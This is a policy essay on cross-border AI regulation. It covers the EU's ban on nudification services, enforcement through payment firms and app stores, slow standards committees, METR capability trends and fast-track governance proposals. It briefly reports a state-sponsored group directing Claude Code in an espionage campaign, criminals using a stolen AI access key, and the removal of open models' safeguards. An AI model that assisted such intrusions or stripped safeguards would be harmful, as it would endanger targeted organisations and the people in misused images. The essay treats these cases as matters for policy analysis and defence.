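A developer can try to escape a country's rules by moving its laboratory or its servers. Moving a laboratory achieves little under EU law, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may even cover models that companies never release publicly. To escape, a developer would also have to give up its European customers. A small website loses less by moving, since it can change its hosting company and still serve the same people.

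Users can also open an account with a company in another country without moving. They may be breaking the law at home, but their regulator has little power over the company unless the company has property or business in the users' country.

Once one country allows a model's weights to be released openly, people in other countries can download them. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the EU now treats someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards as the developer of a new system, and therefore liable for it. This rule is sensible for companies but much less useful against a person who alters a model on a home computer, because the authorities would first have to find out about it.

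Finally, a bad actor can rely on slow enforcement across borders. Police who need records from another country often have to ask its government for legal assistance. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. EU data protection law requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce this against anonymous or offshore operators, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

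### Nudification services and the EU's ban

Nudification services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. They are a useful test because the EU banned them outright, so the aim of the rule is not in dispute.

The AI Act's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbids anyone to market, put into service or use a system that makes sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Koever reports that the ban also applies to general image generators and chatbots unless they have adequate safeguards. At the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children.

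The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the EU's rules on frontier models. A company like xAI has good reason to take that seriously, but an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe doesn't.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box saying they had consent. The investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to process it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test showed that the sites would process a stranger's photograph without any effective check, but it didn't show that they had broken the ban,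 because the picture was not of a real person.

The sites also illustrate several of the escape routes at once. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which European companies can also use for legal work. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. If the EU blocked them completely, they would still keep about five-sixths of their visits.

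One morning is too short a trial to call the ban a failure, but enforcement of this common rule started unevenly across the EU's 27 countries. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the European Commission's AI Office supports them. Germany had given the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comments until January.

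Research on earlier laws offers some evidence that national rules can leave bad actors free, but the findings have several possible explanations. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. He linked 138 women and nine men to such material, and found that members were no less exposed in countries with specific laws against it. He blames weak enforcement. Another explanation is that people abroad can make and post the images, and the law in the victim's country may not reach them. Countries with a worse problem may also have passed laws sooner, which would hide any benefit.

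In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament. They counted 50 as affected, but found live manipulated images of only eight, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which pair a person's biography or portrait with a link to a nudification tool. These pages matter for enforcement because they don't have to host an illegal image. The EU's strongest duties on websites apply only to the largest platforms, and most of the 200 sites were small and often registered or hosted outside the EU.

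### A state group that used an American model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

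National law did little here. The group used Claude, a foreign service that Anthropic did not offer in China. American law already forbade the intrusions, but American courts could not reach people working for the Chinese state in China, and Beijing had no reason to hand them over. Anthropic itself stopped the group's use of Claude. Over ten days, it investigated, banned the accounts as it found them, warned the victims and shared information with the authorities. This was much faster than a ten-month request for legal assistance, but too late for the organisations the group had already broken into.

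Anthropic could do this because the model ran on its own servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the company sees only misuse of its own models and that more skilled attackers may choose other suppliers' models or open ones. In 2025 that meant using a less capable tool, but the loss in capability was much smaller after Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a year later.

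The same methods soon spread to other kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state services had over individuals. In one case, criminals stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A rule requiring AI companies to check their customers' identities would not have caught the criminals at sign-up, because the customer was the victim.

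Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and cites the safeguards on Mythos. These safeguards may well have worked, but attackers also had less opportunity to use either model, because Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to trusted users and released Fable 5 only near the end of the period.

The cases were linked to Russia, Iran and Yemen as well as China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even if China joined common rules and followed them, the supplier would still have to look for misuse linked to the other three countries.

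### Companies that withhold a product

Law-abiding developers sometimes respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of the market. In 2024, Meta withheld from Europe a new Llama model that could understand text, audio, images and video. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment," as quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank. When Meta released the model's weights elsewhere, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. This mainly affected those who obeyed the licence, because it could not physically stop anyone from obtaining a copy.

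This was unusual. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK. These figures include releases delayed or withheld for reasons unrelated to regulation.

The study attributed most of the regulatory delays to the EU's data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act against such models only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The study ended before companies faced those powers, so delays could become more common.

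Withholding a model from Europe protects Europeans from some harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It protects them much less from cyberattacks, since an attacker can use the model in another country. If the model's weights are open, the European release date hardly matters to criminals, who can download the weights once they are published anywhere.

### How often firms really move

The United Nations University argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but names no developer that has done so. Other industries have faced uneven rules for much longer, and economists have spent decades looking for "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industry because their environmental rules are weak.

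Studies of pollution rules have found that some production shifts abroad, but they have not found a general exodus. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change in net imports due to those costs was equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that stricter American air-pollution law led the multinational companies under it to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by 9%. The heavily regulated companies did not especially favour developing countries.

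These averages are modest partly because the most polluting industries find it hard to move, as Ederington, Levinson and Minier argue in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). A company with expensive plants, or with heavy products that it must make near its customers, will tolerate a lot of regulation before it leaves. The effect is larger in industries that can move easily.

Shipping is the extreme case. A shipowner can register a vessel in another country without moving the crew, the cargo or the head office, and ships under a foreign flag make up more than 70% of the world fleet's capacity, according to UN figures. Governments responded partly by inspecting foreign-flagged ships in their own ports. The EU applies the same idea when it regulates every AI model on its market.

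Frontier laboratories look more like heavy industry than like ships because they depend on huge data centres, scarce chips, specialised staff and investors. The American state laws mostly require documents from them, which cost very little next to a training run. A laboratory would need a much stronger reason to leave, and a hard cap on training might be one. Nudification sites are more like ships because they can change their registration, hosting company and web address without losing much.

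Averages can also hide serious harm. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, more recycling of old car batteries moved to Mexico. Few companies moved, but Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that more babies near the Mexican plants were born underweight. With AI, the harm need not stay local. One developer that releases a dangerous open-weight model from a country with lax rules could affect every other country, even if all its competitors stay where they are.

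### Why common rules might not stop criminals either

One objection to uniform rules is that criminals would break them as readily as they break differing national ones. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere and remains common. If every country banned nudification tomorrow, a man who wanted a nude picture of a colleague could still make one with a model on his own computer. A state service would carry on with its government's approval. On this view, international rules would mostly add paperwork for companies that already behave well.

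Common rules won't make criminals respect the law, but they can also apply to the companies criminals rely on. A criminal may need a developer to provide the model, a company to host the website, an app store or search engine to bring in customers, and a payment firm to collect their money. These companies have legitimate business to lose. If all the large ones refuse to help, an abusive service becomes harder to run.

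Research on spam gives this argument some support. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed spam advertisements for medicines, counterfeit goods and software through to the sale. The sellers used many websites and servers, but three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods. McCoy and colleagues found in *Priceless* (2012) that complaints to the card networks could cut sellers off from payment and seriously disrupt their businesses, because banks were much harder to replace than web addresses.

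How much a service loses depends on the share of its income that passes through suppliers under the common rules (*s*) and on the fraction of that income it can switch to other suppliers (*w*).

share of income lost = *s* × (1 − *w*)

Suppose payment firms in the coalition handle 90% of a site's income and then cut it off. The site loses 72% of its income if it can move only a fifth of those payments to other firms, but 18% if it can move four-fifths. Chinese payment and hosting companies could make switching easier, so China's absence can weaken a rule even when the criminal, the victim and the original supplier are all outside China.

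The main suppliers differ a lot in how well this works:

- A few developers run the leading closed models, and they can ban a user within days. A common rule could make them report serious misuse to one another, so that a banned group couldn't simply open an account with a competitor.
- Visa and Mastercard handle a large share of card payments outside China. The nudification sites that offer free samples presumably still need paying customers, so losing card payments would hurt. State services don't depend on selling anything.
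- Two app stores and one search engine reach most phone users outside China. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day of the ban how they were preventing the spread of these apps.
- Hosting is harder to control because thousands of companies offer it. Mantzarlis found the sites relying on Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, but a site that lost this service could look for another or do without.
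- Chip sellers are the most concentrated of all, but they matter mainly for training large models or serving many users. Someone who alters photographs at home needs one ordinary graphics card, and no government is going to license those.

Even when a service has only a few large suppliers, they can be slow to act. Authorities seized the domain of CFake, a large deepfake site, in June 2026. Shultz and colleagues found that, nearly four months later, Google searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it. The dead links probably did limited harm, but removing them would have been much easier than finding an anonymous operator. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop seized domains automatically. They also want the law to require app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

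Such duties can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A payment firm that fears a fine may drop a lawful customer because checking is expensive. In July 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including lawful ones. Open-weight developers have a similar worry. Koever reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making them liable for every possible misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few big companies. A narrow duty to act on specific evidence of abuse would be safer than a general duty to prevent it.

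Once a capable model is available to download, supplier rules can do little beyond making hosts remove it from their sites. Which countries sign an agreement therefore makes no difference for dangerous models already released, but China's participation matters for future ones because its developers lead in open weights.

China could help with enforcement without joining an AI safety organisation. In October 2025, China, the EU and others signed a UN convention on cybercrime. Countries that ratify it must share electronic evidence and make it a crime to spread intimate images without consent. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the same powers against dissidents, which is a serious reason to limit what countries share. The convention could still shorten some investigations of ordinary criminals. It would do little about a state's own hackers, because their own government would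 be answering the requests for evidence.

In the table, a closed route is one that common rules would make too slow or expensive for most potential users, though some will always get through.

| Route | Closed by | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A developer moves its laboratory to a country with weaker rules | Common rules without China, if they cover every model on the members' markets | Chinese laboratories, and developers willing to give up those markets |
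| An abusive website moves to another host | Neither (members' payment firms and app stores can still cut its income) | Sites that use other payment methods or change address often |
| A criminal or state service rents a member company's model from abroad | Common rules without China | Stolen accounts, and attacks that succeed before the supplier notices |
| A criminal rents a Chinese company's model | Common rules with China | Suppliers in other countries outside the rules |
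| Anyone downloads a dangerous open-weight model released in future | Common rules with China | Releases from other countries, and stolen weights |
| Anyone uses an open-weight model that is already public | Neither | Every existing copy |
| An operator in a member country relies on slow enforcement | Common rules without China, if members agree on deadlines | Operators whom nobody can identify |
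| An operator in China relies on slow enforcement | Common rules with China | People whom the Chinese state protects |
| An operator hides in a country that refuses to cooperate | Neither | Most of the problem, apart from pressure on suppliers |
| A state service builds its own model | Neither | Secret projects, even in states that have signed |

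## Whether a standards committee can keep pace with AI

Common rules can close these routes only if they still fit current models when they take effect. Countries usually agree on technical rules through standards committees, which are slow. How much the delay matters depends on the subject of the standard, because some requirements go out of date within months and others last for years.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

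The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, one for each country. In each committee a country can be a participating member, which is expected to vote, or an observer. The directives of ISO/IEC (2026) take a new standard through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time for comments or votes |
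|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, and four or five countries must offer experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed time |
| Committee | Countries comment on one draft after another until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All the national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
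| Approval | They vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The committee first works on a draft by consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors get a hearing but no veto, because the committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition and can carry on if they fail to resolve it. The draft then passes the enquiry and approval votes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

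The usual estimate of three years to develop a standard is still about right. An old ISO planning sheet gives three years as the default and two as the accelerated track. Under the current directives, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. With the extension and the votes at the start and end of the process, a standard could take more than four and a half years.

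Comments and votes take only 38 weeks of this time if every period has its default length and one committee draft is enough. Most of the rest goes on writing the text and settling objections. A committee that began with a text everyone liked could finish in a little over six months by shortening the first vote, skipping the committee stage and publishing straight after the enquiry. That would be unusual for a new and disputed subject.

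### The EU's late standards

In the European Union, a committee's delay held up a law. The AI Act sets out the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, in general terms and relies on "harmonised" standards for the technical detail. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a company following such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

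The European Commission requested the standards in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had until August 2025. That April, the two organisations told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The slides projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, although the high-risk duties were due to begin that August.

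The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. In September 2025 they stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The plan, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

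ISO and IEC allow something similar, but only when the text needs no technical changes. Publishing first and correcting later makes sense for software but is riskier for a document that gives companies legal protection, because a company could rely on a requirement that the committee already knew to be faulty. According to the law firm CMS, several members warned that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

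The EU also postponed the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Those duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first duties that depend on the standards will therefore start more than four years after the request for those standards.

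JTC 21's slow progress is a warning against making a legal duty depend on a committee finishing its standards. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which these standards don't cover. JTC 21 also had to deal with many unrelated uses of AI at once, and a committee with one narrow subject might have finished sooner.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR, an American evaluation group, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The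 best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

At that rate, the horizon would double ten times in 36 months, from 27 hours to nearly 14 years of full-time work. It would grow by about 70% during one 12-week enquiry vote, and more than fivefold during the 38 weeks of ordinary comments and votes.

The thousandfold figure is not a reliable forecast, because small errors in the doubling time compound over three years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring, but a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would give a factor of about 550 or 2,200, respectively. METR (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that older rate, the horizon would grow only about 35-fold in three years,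 to roughly half a year of work.

The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Tenfold increases in task length also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

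METR's tasks may also differ from real work, since most have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection for research and office work. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where a computer can usually check whether a break-in worked, so METR's tasks may be a fairly good guide to one of the main dangers.

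Forecasters have erred in the other direction too. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low because METR had already put a new model at about 12 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 27 hours measured in November is close to her January prediction, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

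The case against a test standard that takes three years to write holds at either rate. Even at the slower one, if a committee chose its test questions at the start, models' horizons would have grown 35-fold by the time it published the standard.

### Which requirements go out of date

METR's own experience shows how quickly AI progress can make a test outdated. METR released its larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026. Five weeks later Cotra, who by then worked there, called the set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The uncertainty range for one model was 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it was using new, harder tasks. METR had this problem without the national delegations and 12-week ballots that slow a standards committee, so a faster committee would not have avoided it.

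Thresholds also go out of date quickly. A limit on training computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. So does a pass mark on a test, because a score that only the most dangerous model can reach this year may be common next year.

Procedural requirements last much longer. A rule that a company must report a serious incident within 72 hours, name the model and preserve the records would work as well for a model ten times as capable. So would rules on who may audit a company, what the auditor may see and whom the company must tell about a bad result. ISO and IEC first published their main standard for managing information security, ISO/IEC 27001, in 2005 and have revised it only in 2013 and 2022. It has lasted because it requires a company to find and deal with its own weaknesses, and doesn't list particular attacks.

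But a durable standard of this kind leaves the hardest judgement to someone else, so a company could follow a good audit procedure exactly and still test its model for the wrong things. Even definitions can become outdated. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, published its vocabulary of AI terms in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then had to start work on an amendment for generative AI.

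Under a sensible standard, a committee could take two or three years over the procedure for reporting, security and audits, while a small technical group chose the tests and thresholds and replaced them every few months. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule works in much the same way. The incident scale in OpenAI's September proposal belongs with the committee, and its measures of automated research probably belong with the technical group.

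The technical group would still need people to design tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is therefore making tests obsolete faster than it can help replace them. This may change soon, but for now the supply of good test designers limits how quickly any organization can update its standards.

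### Faster ways to write rules

Governments and companies have tried or proposed several quicker methods:

| Design | Speed | Binding force | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Just over nine months to write | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | 13 independent experts, after comments from about 1,000 participants |
| NIST's "zero drafts" | Months for a first outline, then the usual committee stages | None | NIST, then a standards committee |
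| Hassabis's standards body | Running within months, with reviews of up to 30 days | Voluntary at first, later a condition for selling in the United States | A board of technical experts and open-source representatives |
| White House Accord | Three to four months from signing to the deadlines | Voluntary | Each company, for its own controls |

The EU code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Over the same period, work on standards for high-risk systems under the same law stalled. The main difference was that the 13 experts who led the drafting of the code had to listen to the participants but didn't need a vote of 34 national bodies.

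The code is also the most binding of the four. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it if it doesn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but the signatories the Commission named in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer. Much of the safety chapter is procedural, requiring each company to write its own framework and define its own risk levels. That should help the chapter last, but the Commission will have to judge whether those levels are sensible.

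NIST, the American standards agency, is trying to speed up the formal process by writing "zero drafts", early texts that anyone can comment on before NIST submits them to a standards committee. It began in 2025, and its first subjects included documentation and testing. The approach fits ISO and IEC rules, under which whoever proposes a standard is already asked to supply a first draft if possible. A good zero draft could save much of the time spent on preparation and some of the time spent on debate in committee. It cannot shorten the voting periods, and the resulting standard would still be voluntary. Zero drafts are most useful for requirements that go out of date slowly.

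**Demis Hassabis**, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. Under the plan in Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would work like this:

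1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, updates them regularly and counts any model above certain scores as a frontier model.
2. Developers of those models voluntarily share each new one for review, up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the review has proved reliable, every frontier model has to pass it before release in the United States.
4. Developers work with the body to fix critical weaknesses that come to light after release.

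*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. This design deals best with ageing thresholds because it allows for changing them often. Thirty days is short but not unreasonable, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and the horizon grows by only about a fifth in 30 days at the November rate. Tests for biological weapons may well take longer.

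Hassabis wanted the body to be operational "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A voluntary review could start that quickly, but a compulsory one would need a new law. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires those who deal with the public to belong to such a body. Changing FINRA's rules can also be slow, because the SEC normally has to approve changes and can spend up to 240 days on a disputed one. An AI body that copied this arrangement would need to keep its benchmarks out of the rules that require approval.

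Amodei wants a stricter regulator, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency's decisions would be binding, but it would probably take longer to set up because Congress would have to act before it could review anything. In July the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA that Bessent was involved in developing, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

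The **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** came first. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

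- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

No standards committee could match that pace, but the companies can meet most of these deadlines by appointing people and publishing plans. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company sets its own minimum standards. An auditor can therefore check whether a company kept its promises, but has no common measure of whether those promises were good enough. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

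Two people who run or work for audit firms have complained about the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole and asks who audits the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar argument. Both of their firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but the two are right that an unqualified auditor could approve almost anything. Rules for auditors go out of date slowly, so a committee could write them properly while the first audits went ahead under temporary ones.

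### Speed and industry influence

The obvious objection to the quicker designs is that they are quick because they leave out people who would disagree. The accord's six signatories are all American companies, and they do not include Microsoft or Amazon. The laboratories would fund Hassabis's proposed body. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed his idea. Their support may mean that the plan is workable, or that Microsoft, which the body would regulate, expects the rules to be mild.

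FINRA's record gives some reason to worry. In 2009 a committee of its board found that its examiners had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud years earlier and had failed to pursue them properly. But the SEC, a government agency with no industry funding of that kind, also missed both Stanford's fraud and Bernard Madoff's larger one for years. An AI regulator, public or private, could fail if its staff lacked skill or didn't want to challenge powerful firms.

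Slow committees are also vulnerable to industry influence, because experts have to attend meetings for years and a large company can pay for that more easily than a charity or trade union can. According to the European Ombudsman, a group finishing a report on JTC 21 asked the Commission in January 2025 about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. The emergency measures later that year probably made any imbalance worse, because the small drafting group came from experts who were already active, which favoured those who had been able to take part. Several key people opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

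Openness about the text and independent decision-makers do more to protect the public than a long drafting process, which isn't enough on its own. The EU code came close to this, because the companies could comment on the text but did not write it. Hassabis's plan for a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", as quoted by SiliconANGLE, could work similarly if the companies had no say in appointments and could not cut the board's budget after a bad review. The accord has no comparable safeguard for the content of each company's standards.

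Companies have to take part somehow, because they know the most about their own models. They can most safely contribute by helping to design tests, since outsiders can check whether a test works. Their conflict of interest is much clearer when they help choose the pass mark. Temporary rules would also limit the damage from regulatory capture. If a threshold expired after six months unless the board renewed it, lobbyists would have to persuade the board at each renewal.

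### What China's membership would change

China would slow such a body less than critics might expect, at least through the formal rules. China already belongs to ISO and IEC, and SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. China has one vote there, like every other participating member. If the ten-member network of safety institutes added China and adopted the ISO and IEC voting rule, blocking a text would take three negative votes out of eleven, so China would need two allies.

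The European experience supports the same conclusion. JTC 21 missed its deadlines even though it had no Chinese national member and most of its member countries share the same law. Disagreements among friendly countries, inexperienced drafters and an overloaded programme were enough to delay it. The same reasoning would not apply to a body that required unanimity.

American policy could cause more delay than Chinese votes. In May 2019 the United States restricted exports of technology to Huawei, and some American companies held back in standards meetings where Huawei was present because they were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details. The Commerce Department didn't issue a rule allowing these discussions until June 2020, so a measure aimed at China reduced American engineers' influence in those meetings for about a year. An AI body with Chinese members would need a clear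 exemption from export controls before its first meeting.

Chinese companies can also be active in committees. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. This is a reason for other countries to send enough experts and to keep political control over content out of the definition of safety. It does little to justify excluding China from work on subjects such as incident reports, where a common form would not be worth much unless Chinese developers used it too.

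Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, and it mainly affects testing, the part of the work that has to move fast. The best tests for cyber and biological dangers have to stay private. American officials would not share them with Beijing, and adding China would probably make allies share less with one another too. A coalition could therefore keep the tests to itself and write the rules on reporting and audits with China, since a delay of a year or two in those rules would do much less harm.

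A limit on training doesn't fit this division, because it needs China's agreement but goes out of date quickly. Even if the limit fell automatically, Washington and Beijing would have to agree in advance on who determines whether it has fallen far enough.
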